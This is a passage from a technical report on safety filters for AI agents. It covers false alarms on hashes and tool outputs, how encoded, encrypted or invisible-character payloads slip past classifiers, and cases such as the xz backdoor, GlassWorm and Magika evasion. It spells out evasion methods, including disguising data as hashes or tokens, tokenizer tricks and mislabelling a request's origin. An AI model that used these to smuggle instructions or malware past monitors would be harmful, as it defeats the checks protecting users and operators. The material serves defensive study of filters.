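Some developers try to prevent this. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for agents, lists common disguises and pairs each with a harmless lookalike. For example, the lookalike for a request about cracking a password, with random digits inserted into the words, is a question about the delivery of order A7B3D. The lookalike for a base64 string that an agent is told to execute is one that decodes to "Hello World". Such pairs train a classifier not to flag text for its form alone. They also suggest that the developers expected false flags, but they don't show how often these occur.

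Biswas came closest to measuring how filters respond to suspicious form, by placing the same injected instructions in different surroundings. ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own, 0.007 inside 600 characters of coherent text, and 0.600 inside 600 characters of meaningless padding. Length can't explain the difference between the last two scores, since both texts were equally long.

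This result is limited evidence about machine data. The padding raised the score only slightly, and most of the gap came from coherent text lowering it. The instructions were real attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that padding would raise the score of harmless text. It also doesn't show that hashes would have the same effect as the padding, which Biswas describes only as neutral. Prompt Guard 2's score stayed near zero whatever surrounded the instructions. Still, if coherent prose generally lowers ProtectAI v2's score, a tool output made of identifiers and short field names contains little that would lower it.

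### Unfamiliar form

A filter may also flag data it never learned to treat as harmful. Training determines a classifier's scores on text like its examples, but its scores on very different text can be high or low for no good reason. Liu tested this by changing how text looked while keeping most of its content.

Many of the README passages that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu stripped out the markup, PIGuard's false-positive rate on README files fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed, going from 73.1% to 74.3%.

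These two tests don't fully separate the effect of unfamiliar form from that of suspicious words, because markup and field names also contain words. A test of Sheltron, a 2026 detector that accepts a label stating where a text came from, comes closer. When Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", the false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo, it fell from 28.6% to 10.6%. The outputs were identical in both runs, so their wording alone can't explain the difference.

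Sheltron also has a separate place for trusted text. When Liu added the user's request there, a use that Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover, the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, probably because Sheltron's training included no inputs arranged that way.

Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard catch that attack inside a record. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those attacks and 55.8% of those that contained a new one. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and it caught all of the attacks, though none of them appeared in the training data that Liu could check.

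Filters don't always flag unfamiliar kinds of data. The published descriptions of Prompt Guard 2 mention no training on agent data, yet it flagged almost none of the tool outputs. Prismor flagged 57.7% of ordinary text but only 6.5% of AgentDojo outputs. Biswas found that Prompt Guard 2 reacts mostly to harmful wording, which may explain both why it flagged so few tool outputs and why it missed some attacks. At the threshold of 0.004, the larger version missed 69% of attacks that only told a model to change its output, for example by translating or encoding it.

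Stripping markup and labelling sources takes little effort and spares an agent many interruptions from false alarms, but it doesn't make a detector better at telling attacks from data. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at 1% false positives. Sheltron caught 20.1% with the correct label, down from 30.3% with the vague one.

Of the three explanations, unfamiliar form has the best support for structured records. It may also explain alarms on hashes, but that is an inference, because these experiments changed the text around the data or its label, and none varied a hash.

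### An experiment on hashes

The right fix depends on why the filter flags harmless data. If it reacts to words that appear by chance, it could ignore matches inside identifiers, as Metabase's filter now does. If it has learned to associate hashes with harm, it needs harmless hashes in its training data, similar to the examples GitHub used for its secret scanner. If the data's form is unfamiliar, developers could train the filter on ordinary tool outputs or give it the source of each text.

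A researcher could test each explanation separately by changing one thing at a time in several thousand harmless `git log` entries. To test whether words that appear by chance trigger the filter, the researcher would put "dead" into a hash, then replace it with four hexadecimal digits that don't spell a word. Both versions would need to have the same number of tokens, so that input length didn't affect the comparison. The same test on base64 could use words like "kill" or "bomb", which contain letters that hexadecimal doesn't use.

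Next, the researcher would replace each hash with text that is just as unpredictable but that attackers have no reason to use, such as a row of random temperature readings. If the filter gives high scores to anything unfamiliar, the readings should score about as high as the hash. If it has learned to associate encoded-looking text with attacks, the hash should score higher.

A firmer test would be to train several copies of a small detector. One would be trained on attacks in both plain and encoded form, another on the same attacks in plain form only, and a third on the encoded attacks plus extra harmless tool outputs stripped of all hashes and encodings. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the score of an ordinary commit entry.

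| Change | Chance words | Learned suspicion of encodings | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a chance word in the hash | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Replace the hash with random temperature readings | Falls if the hash contained a chance word | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Train without encoded attacks | Stays the same | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Train with extra tool outputs that contain no hashes | Stays the same | Falls little, if at all | Falls if the record was unfamiliar |

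The extra training in the last row might make no difference if the filter is familiar with commit records but not with hashes. The temperature readings would then be the better test. Several causes could also act together, so the researcher should try the changes in combination as well as separately.

With a commercial filter, outsiders could make only the first two changes and would usually see only whether the filter blocked the text. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 entries in each group. An open detector returns a score for every entry, so the researcher could compare each entry's score with that of its altered version and would probably need far fewer entries. The researcher could also see score increases too small to cross the default threshold, which could still cause blocks in a filter with a wide safety margin like Anthropic's.

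## What harmful content can hide in encoded data

Encoded data is dangerous when the model, or a computer on which the agent runs commands, can recover a harmful message that the filter cannot. A filter that skips a base64 string may miss such a message, because the model may be able to read the string easily. Skipping a commit hash is safe because nobody can recover a message from one.

| Data | Small filter | Language model alone | Agent that can run code |
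|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or random identifier | Nothing to recover | Nothing to recover | Nothing to recover |
| Plain text in a log field or comment | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Short message in base64 or hexadecimal | Often cannot read it | Usually reads it | Reads it |
| Message under several layers of encoding | Cannot read it | Often loses track | Usually reads it |
| Compressed file | Cannot read it | Can hardly read it | Reads it |
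| Encrypted message with the key nearby | Cannot read it | Sometimes reads it, if the cipher is simple | Often reads it |
| Encrypted message without the key | Cannot read it | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |

The gap is in the four rows from base64 to encryption with the key nearby. Suppose attackers send 100 encoded requests and the model can decode 99 of them. If the filter skips encoded text, all 99 of those reach the model. If it scans the text without decoding it and catches 2%, about 97 get through, compared with about ten if it decodes the text first and catches 90%. Most of the loss therefore comes from not decoding, and skipping the text is only slightly worse than scanning it in encoded form. The model may still refuse a request it has decoded, so not all of these would be successful attacks.

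### What models from 2024 could find

Morales and colleagues measured one side of this gap with 336 ordinary JavaScript programs. They put an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, in each program and then made twelve disguised versions of each. Of the four versions without encryption, one wrote the address in base64, one renamed the variables, one added code that never runs, and one rearranged the program's structure. The other eight encrypted the address with either XOR, which simply combines each byte with a key, or AES-256, a strong standard cipher. All eight included the key and the code to decrypt the address.

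GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Grok-2 reported an address in every unencrypted version but almost never in an encrypted one. The fifth model, Cohere's small Command-R7B, missed only 1% of the addresses in base64 but found none after the structural changes.

When Gemini reported an address, it gave the wrong one about 12% of the time, and one wrong address came up 206 times in the study. This is another reason to leave decoding to ordinary software, as Google does in CASCADE.

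The failures on encrypted programs are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt allowed only a short answer in a fixed format, so the models had no room to work through the calculation. Undoing XOR takes one small operation per byte, while AES-256 takes fourteen rounds of more complicated ones. The models also date from around 2024. The results are useful as history, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to decide what a current agent can read.

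### What current models can decode without tools

Even small models now decode short base64 strings almost perfectly. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash on texts containing encoded phrases of up to 20 characters. They told the models which encoding to expect, and the prompt mentioned no tools. Each model recovered 86 or 87 of the 87 base64 phrases and 53 to 55 of the 56 hexadecimal ones.

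Real attacks are usually longer and have more layers. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains 634 real malicious scripts. Two security experts identified by hand the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names in each script. The models then had to find these items without running anything. The table shows the share the models found, grouped by the work needed to recover an item.

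| What the model had to do | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the item as written | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| Put its pieces back in order | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| Undo one encoding | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Undo two steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Undo three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Follow logic specific to the script | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

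Qwen3-8B is about the size of a large safety filter, though it isn't one. It recovered about one in six items behind a single layer of encoding, while GPT-5.6 Terra recovered about four in five. The gap was widest at two layers. With three or more, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly failed too, recovering four items, though only 21 were tested. A deeply nested message is therefore dangerous mainly when the agent has tools to unpack it.

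Kim and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, decoding tools. The share of plainly written items it found rose from 67% to 73%, but it found fewer of the items that needed reordering or decoding. The extra steps sometimes led it to produce answers that the researchers' software couldn't use. This favours a filter whose software decodes every candidate string automatically, so that a small model doesn't have to decide when and how to use a decoder.

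The scripts can also be too long for a filter to process at once. The recent JavaScript samples averaged about 326,000 tokens, which would fill a 512-token window more than 600 times. Malicious scripts often assemble an address from parts in different places, so a filter that processes one window at a time could check every part without detecting the full address.

### What agents with tools can decrypt

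Encryption is a much weaker barrier when a model can run code and the key is recoverable. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 432 small programs built from 48 encryption algorithms. Each program encrypts the user's input and compares the result with a stored encrypted text. To find the right input, the model had to identify the algorithm, recover the key and decrypt the stored text. Some programs contained the whole key, some contained fragments of it, and others generated it from a fixed starting number.

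GPT-5.4 recovered the hidden text in 59% of cases when given a command line and three attempts per program. Human experts scored 92 out of 100 for the whole analysis, compared with 64 for GPT-5.4, even though the experts worked only on the 48 programs with the strongest disguise.

A harder test from August 2026 shows how quickly this is changing. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines and compiled them into 262 versions. Many versions had extra protection, such as encrypted code that the program decrypts only when needed. For each version, agents with standard analysis tools had to complete six tasks, such as working out a secret network protocol or undoing the effects of simulated malware.

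GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 82.3% of graded runs, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. The extra protection reduced Fable's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32 and Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, but reduced Astra's by only 0.10. Astra's result excludes 81 runs that couldn't be graded, many because the model refused for safety reasons. The tasks also involved much more than decrypting one message, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would recover a hidden instruction. Given these results, though, a developer can no longer assume that an agent will fail to read something because it is encrypted.

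Checking the output of a decryption command, as suggested earlier, works only if the output includes the decrypted text. If a command decrypts a program and runs it immediately, the filter may have only the program's results to check.

### Whether the filter failed to read or failed to act

When a filter passes an encoded harmful request, it may not have understood the text, or it may have understood the text and still judged it safe. The first problem calls for a decoder or a more capable filter, and the second for better training on which requests to block. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and 19 disguises.

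The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise harmful requests written in plain text as the filter processed them. They then applied the same probe to the disguised requests. If the probe detected harm in a request that the filter labelled "safe", the filter had apparently registered the harmful content but not used it in its verdict.

Neither filter blocked more than two of the 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher. Llama Guard probably couldn't decode most of these, since the general model it was built on couldn't decode 12 of the 19 disguises. The model WildGuard was built on failed on 14. But the probe was too unreliable on ciphers to confirm this. In an early analysis, it seemed to show that Llama Guard had decoded and still passed 77% of requests in a shifted alphabet that its underlying model couldn't decode at all. Zhang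 and colleagues discarded most such results after controlling for the length of the text and for requests the probe had already seen.

Llama Guard and WildGuard blocked most harmful requests in which invisible characters separated the visible letters. However, Llama Guard apparently decoded but still passed about eight in 100, and WildGuard about seven. Better training could reduce these failures, but it would do little against a cipher that the filter can't read.

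Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in wide Latin letters, while WildGuard blocked none, so a developer can't assume that one filter will catch a disguise because another does. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that either filter blocked text just because it looked encoded. Anthropic, by contrast, warned that hashes and base64 could by themselves trigger the filters on Sonnet 4.5.

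A filter can't catch harmful content in a type of input it can't receive. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a text-only filter blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text, but none when the same words were sent as an image.

### When two readers split a word differently

Two models can interpret the same text differently even when none of it is encoded, because their tokenizers may split it differently. In the toy vocabulary described earlier, "newest" is one token, but a tokenizer built from other text might split it into "new" and "est". The models would then receive the same six letters as different tokens, and each model has learned what its tokens usually mean from its own training data.

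Unusual spellings matter most for a small classifier, which may rely heavily on a few tokens that were common in the attacks it was trained on. If a spelling changes how the tokenizer splits a word, the classifier may not connect the new tokens with the word it learned. A large model has seen far more misspelled and broken text, so it can often still work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

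A classifier's vulnerability to such changes seems to depend on its tokenizer. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that classifiers using BPE or the related method WordPiece were vulnerable, while those using Unigram were not. Unigram chooses the most probable way to split a word, whereas BPE applies its merges in a fixed order.

Meta changed the tokenization in Prompt Guard 2 to deal with this kind of problem. Its model card lists manipulated spaces and fragmented words among the attacks it should resist. The filter's low false-positive rates on tool outputs were measured on harmless data, so they don't show how well the change works. Schulz and colleagues also mention attacks designed for Prompt Guard 2 and Unigram tokenizers, but these often garble the text too much for the target model to interpret fully, which makes them less useful to an attacker.

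A developer could also give the filter the same tokenizer as the model it protects. Both would then split words the same way, but the filter would still have learned less than the model about unusual spellings. Cleaning up characters and spacing before tokenization helps with some of these spellings, and training the filter on varied spellings could help with others.

### The xz backdoor

Attackers have already hidden malicious code in data that reviewers couldn't read. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard system for remote login. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer.

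Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils and described it on the oss-security mailing list on March 29, 2024. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files in the project's test folder. Such files are normal in a compression project, which needs both valid and damaged examples to test its software. The project's notes explained that people had made many of the test files by hand, so reviewers had no source code to compare them with and could not see what the two added files were for.

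A build script, which tells a computer how to turn source code into a working program, started the extraction. The altered script was in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded but not in the public Git repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository missed the step that made the test files dangerous.

Automated checks had gaps too. In 2023, Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with unexpected inputs, to test this project without a feature that the backdoor later used. Many scanners also check test folders less thoroughly. A malware scanner with the same path rule as GitHub's password scanner would have skipped both files.

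Freund found the backdoor through its effects. SSH logins were using more processor time than usual, and Valgrind, a program that looks for memory errors, reported problems. When he timed a failed login, it took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to the compression library.

Freund pointed out that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files, and comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script. A filter for a coding agent could look for similar signs, such as a build command that reads from a folder of test data. These signs are easier to interpret than the results of trying to decompress every file, which would not have been a reliable defence because a test folder is supposed to contain damaged files that fail to decompress.

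### GlassWorm's invisible code

In October 2025 the security company Koi reported an attack it named GlassWorm, which used malicious extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editors compatible with Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. The attackers had written part of the extensions' code in Unicode characters that editors do not display, so a reviewer saw only blank space in its place.

The extensions stole login details for GitHub and npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The attackers could use these logins to spread the malware further. Koi counted about 35,800 downloads. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, thought this overstated the number of people affected because bots had inflated the count.

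According to Koi, the invisible text also got past tools that scan code for suspicious content. Koi's own system flagged a new version of an extension called CodeJoy because its behaviour had changed. Researchers then opened the source code and noticed a large gap between two lines.

A filter can detect these characters more easily than an encrypted message. Each has its own Unicode number whether or not it appears on screen, so a program can count them. A few have legitimate uses, but a long run of them in source code is very unusual. The scanners could have caught this with a rule for invisible characters, without a more capable model.

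In both cases, some readable code had to turn the hidden data into a running program. The xz attack needed the altered build script, and GlassWorm needed a visible piece of JavaScript, because JavaScript can't run invisible characters by itself. A scanner that can't interpret the hidden data can therefore look for the code that does. Looking for that code helps less when a language model reads the data, because the model can decode a base64 string without any instructions in the file.

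### What a filter can safely skip

If a string really is a hash or a random identifier, a filter can skip its contents, whichever model receives it. The filter can also let encrypted data through unread if the agent has no way to get the key. If the key might be in another file or arrive later, the system has to check any decrypted text before the agent acts on it. It also has to stop the agent from decrypting and running a program in one step, or confine that step to a sandbox. A chatbot without tools needs fewer precautions because it has to do the decryption itself.

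A filter can safely skip compressed files and other binary data while the agent only stores or copies them, but not once a command unpacks, builds or runs them. Ignoring the xz test files in storage would have done no harm by itself, but the filter would have needed to examine the build that used them.

The filter should decode base64 and hexadecimal text and judge the result, because even small current models can read these encodings. It can reasonably skip very short strings, since 16 characters of base64 hold at most 12 characters of English, but only if it also limits how many can appear together. It should at least count invisible characters, and it should check free-text fields the same way it checks any other prose.

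Any exemption that depends on what a model can't decode needs retesting whenever the model changes. Layers of protection hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's ability to understand a program, but a developer who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that they would often stop an agent from understanding it.

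## Whether a data type can be trusted when someone may fake it

A filter can safely skip a commit hash, but only if the string really is one. If the filter skips everything that looks like a hash, an attacker who learns this can disguise other data as a hash. A rule based on data type therefore needs a reliable way to identify the type. The filter can inspect the string, rely on formats with a built-in check, or use a record of where the string came from.

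Each method can fail because harmless data happens to resemble another type or because someone disguised the data. A method that almost never fails by accident may still fail every time against an attacker.

### What the characters can't show

A program that has only the characters cannot tell a commit hash from a random 40-digit hexadecimal key. With both Git's hash function and a good key generator, any string of 40 hexadecimal digits is about as likely as any other. GitHub's access tokens used to have this form, and GitHub called them "indistinguishable" from hashes.

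An attacker could also disguise encrypted text as commit hashes. Forty hexadecimal digits hold 20 bytes, enough for 20 characters of English, so a fake log with 200 hashes could carry 4,000 characters. A filter that decoded the digits would get noise, just as it does from a real hash, but the agent would still have to decrypt the message before acting on it.

### How well Magika identifies files

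Whole files are easier to identify because they have headers, keywords and a typical layout. Google's Magika is a small neural network that names a file's type from its content alone. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained the first version on 24 million files of 113 types and tested it on 1.2 million others. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

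Magika's average F1 was 99%, while the best older tool reached 88%, counting only the types it supported. Most older tools rely on handwritten patterns, which small changes can break. For example, the `file` command recognised one line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that Magika 1.0 covers more than 200 types and can distinguish JSON from JSONL, which has one record per line. The project's current guide, Google's *Magika*, still gives average precision and recall of about 99%.

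An agent's filter would probably do worse than that. The test contained equal numbers of nearly every type, while agents read a lot of Markdown and plain text, on which the first version scored 92% and 84%. It was also slightly less accurate on files under about 100 bytes, because it more often fell back on a generic label. "Commit hash" was not one of its types, and its developers had trained it to label random characters as plain text, so it would probably label a lone hash as text, which is correct but doesn't help the filter.

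The test also provides little evidence about files that attackers have disguised. Fratantonio and colleagues left out any file from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that an antivirus program had flagged, because such files are more likely to hide their type.

### Files made to mislead

Gmail uses Magika to help choose a specialised malware scanner for each attachment, so a wrong label can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested this with seven common formats in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases and left the files valid. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. Gmail was then using the model Google had published, so the researchers could study it in full.

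Google has since changed Gmail's version to process files with a secret key. In tests, even an attacker with a lot of computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This is a large improvement, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can change more bytes, and that someone who obtained the private model could still succeed.

Training the model on disguised files made it less accurate on ordinary ones. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. A developer who makes a classifier harder to fool may therefore have to accept more errors on ordinary files.

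Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, gives an example of each kind of failure. Magika labelled a harmless base64 message as PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, and a detector for malicious PowerShell then blocked it. Lagadec thinks Magika had learned that PowerShell scripts often contain base64. In the other example, Lagadec made a simple change to more than 1,000 malicious scripts, and Magika labelled them all as plain text.

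A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats, such as a picture that is also a program, so it has more than one correct type. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found 15 real attacks that used polyglots. The best existing tool had an F1 of 93.3% at spotting polyglots and 83.7% at naming all their formats. The researchers' own detector reached 99.2%, but they tested it on files they had generated by copying known attacks, so it might do worse on a new technique.

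Short strings can have the same problem, as with commit hashes that are also valid base64, so a filter should check every plausible reading.

Lagadec recommends checking a file's extension as well as its content. This works for ordinary files because the operating system uses the extension to choose which program opens them. It works less well for an agent, because a language model can read the words in a file whatever its extension.

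Relying on file names can also leave some files unscanned. One type of scan in Google Cloud's tool for finding sensitive data skips files it doesn't recognise, including those with no extension or an unusual one such as `.dat`, according to Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*. Whoever names a file therefore has some control over whether it is scanned.

### Formats that contain their own check

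In 2021 GitHub introduced access tokens that a scanner can recognise without asking GitHub. A personal token starts with `ghp_`, followed by 30 random letters and digits, then six characters that encode a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from other characters in the token. A scanner repeats the calculation, and if the result doesn't match the checksum, the string isn't a valid token.

The prefix contains an underscore, which hexadecimal and standard base64 don't use, so a hash in either encoding can't match it by accident. GitHub forecast that the prefix alone would reduce the false-positive rate of its secret scanning to 0.5%, and that the checksum would remove nearly all the remaining false positives.

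A random value has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being the correct 32-bit checksum. Six random characters from an alphabet of 62 letters and digits are even less likely to be correct, with a chance of 1 in 62^6, or about 1 in 57 billion.

Payment card numbers have a much weaker check. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. The short number 1230 passes, because 0 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, while 1240 gives 12 and fails. This catches most typing mistakes, but one random number in ten passes.

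Data-loss tools, which look for sensitive data leaving a company, use this check to find card numbers. About 100 of 1,000 random 16-digit order numbers in a log would also pass, so the tools need other evidence, such as the first digits that card brands use or the word "card" nearby.

Neither checksum stops a deliberate fake, because anyone can calculate it. In the *Draft ASF token standard FAQ*, which covers a proposal for its own tokens, the Apache Software Foundation's tooling team thinks a prefix and a 16-bit checksum would probably be enough against accidental matches. Stopping deliberate fakes would take a checksum that depends on a secret key, or a digital signature. With a secret key, every scanner would need a copy, and with signatures, the issuer would have to protect its signing key for years.

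Few people have a reason to fake a token if it would only cause a false alarm in a secret scanner, but attackers would have a reason if a safety filter let tokens through unread. They could encode about 22 bytes of any data in the 30 random characters, then add the right prefix and checksum.

Formats also change. In April 2026 GitHub began replacing the tokens it issues to apps with signed ones of about 520 characters (GitHub, 2026). A scanner that expects exactly 36 characters after the prefix may miss the new tokens. Only GitHub can check the signature, so an outside filter can't use it to tell a real token from a fake. If a filter exempted anything with the new shape, an attacker could fit more than 300 characters of text, encoded in base64, into a fake token.

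A prefix doesn't always identify the issuer, either. According to Semgrep's *Secrets Story*, DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both start with `sk-`.

### Where the string came from

The software that runs an agent can use evidence from outside the string. It started the command, so it can tell that an output came from `git rev-parse HEAD`, which prints the hash of the current commit. It can also use Git to check whether the project contains a commit with that hash.

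An attacker can't pass this lookup just by using the right kind of characters. In a project with a million commits, a random 40-digit string has a chance of about 7 × 10^−43 of matching one. Someone who can add commits can get a new hash into the project, but Git calculates that hash from the commit. To make its first eight digits spell a chosen four-letter word in hexadecimal, the attacker would have to try about 4.3 billion versions of the commit, and each further letter would multiply the work by 256. An attacker therefore can't fit an instruction into a genuine commit hash.

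The lookup works even on a hash that a stranger mentions in a bug report. Once Git confirms the hash, the filter can skip it but still has to check the words around it. The agent can't look up many other identifiers this way. A random UUID may exist only in another company's database, and a hash may belong to a project that the agent hasn't downloaded.

Knowing which command produced a value is weaker evidence than a successful lookup of that value, because even a trusted tool such as `git log` can return a field that an outsider wrote. The software therefore has to record each field's origin separately.

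The record of origin must also refer to something nobody else can take over. An automated job on GitHub asks a cloud provider for access by presenting a label, which used to contain only names, such as `repo:octocat/my-repo`. If the owner gave up a name and somebody else registered it, the new owner could produce the same label and might get the old project's access. GitHub (2026) has added permanent ID numbers to the label, and projects created after June 18, 2026 use them automatically. An agent's software could make the same mistake if it trusted a tool or file by name alone.

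Origin is much less useful against a dishonest user. A model provider that filters requests from customers' own software receives the text and the customer's description of it. A customer who wants help with malware could label the request as output from `git`. Declaring the right source greatly reduced Sheltron's false alarms in Liu's tests, but Sheltron could not verify the declaration. A provider can rely on origin if it runs the tools itself, or if it only needs to protect an honest customer from outsiders.

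### Accidents and disguises compared

| Evidence | Accidental error | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Characters of a short string | Cannot separate a hash from a random key | An attacker can write encrypted data as a hash |
| Content of a whole file (Magika) | About 1% of undisguised test files | 13 changed bytes fooled the published model in 90% of cases |
| Card number checksum | One random number in ten passes | Anyone can calculate it |
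| GitHub's 2021 checksum | About one random string in 57 billion passes | Anyone can calculate it |
| Command that produced the output | Rare if the output has only one kind of data | Fails for fields that outsiders can write |
| Lookup in the repository | Practically none | Works unless the attacker controls the agent's software or its copy of Git |

A filter needs stronger evidence of a data type to skip a check than to add one. If it decodes anything that looks like base64 and checks both the original and the decoded text, an attacker gains nothing by making other data look like base64. Faking a GitHub token is equally useless if the filter masks outgoing strings that pass GitHub's checksum, because only the attacker's own text gets masked. But if the filter skips anything that looks like a hash, an attacker can avoid the check by disguising text as a hash. Inspection and checksums are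 therefore good enough for adding checks, while an exemption should depend on a lookup or on a field that no outsider can write.

Gmail's use of Magika shows how easily a developer can miss this distinction. A false label could keep a file away from the scanner that would have caught it, even though the label seemed only to choose among scanners.

Requiring stronger evidence means exempting fewer strings. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs, a first step that recognised 95% of the 2,000 outputs with identifiers left 174 alarms, of which about 6% were real. That assumed no attack passed as an identifier, but attackers who knew the rule would try to disguise their attacks as identifiers. If the software exempted only identifiers it could confirm by lookup, and this covered 80% of the 2,000 outputs, there would be 474 alarms. These would still include all ten attacks, but only about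 2% of the alarms would be real.

### A test that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from testing type-aware filters on real agent traffic, against attackers who know the rules. Researchers could record the sessions of working agents, including the command and field behind each string. They would then run three versions of the same filter: one with no rules for data types, one that identifies types by inspecting the string, and one that identifies them by origin and lookups. The share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm would show how much each version helps ordinary users.

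The attackers would get the written rules and a copy of the filter. Like real outsiders, they could file bug reports, choose user names and submit commits, but they could not alter the agent's software. An attack would count as successful only if the agent acted on it. The researchers should also report how many attempts each success took, since a disguise that works after ten attempts is a bigger problem than one that takes ten million.

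Nasr and colleagues did something similar for one part of Gmail, and Magika's 99% score on ordinary files poorly predicted how it would do against their attacks. There seems to be no comparable published test for agents, since Liu's attacks were fixed in advance and secret-scanner benchmarks mostly contain accidental leaks.

If the version based on inspection withstood attacks, developers could use simple patterns instead of tracking origins. If only the version based on origin did, exemptions would have to come from the software that runs the agent, because a separate filter that receives only text could not verify them. If attackers easily got past both, developers would have little reason to exempt any data by type.
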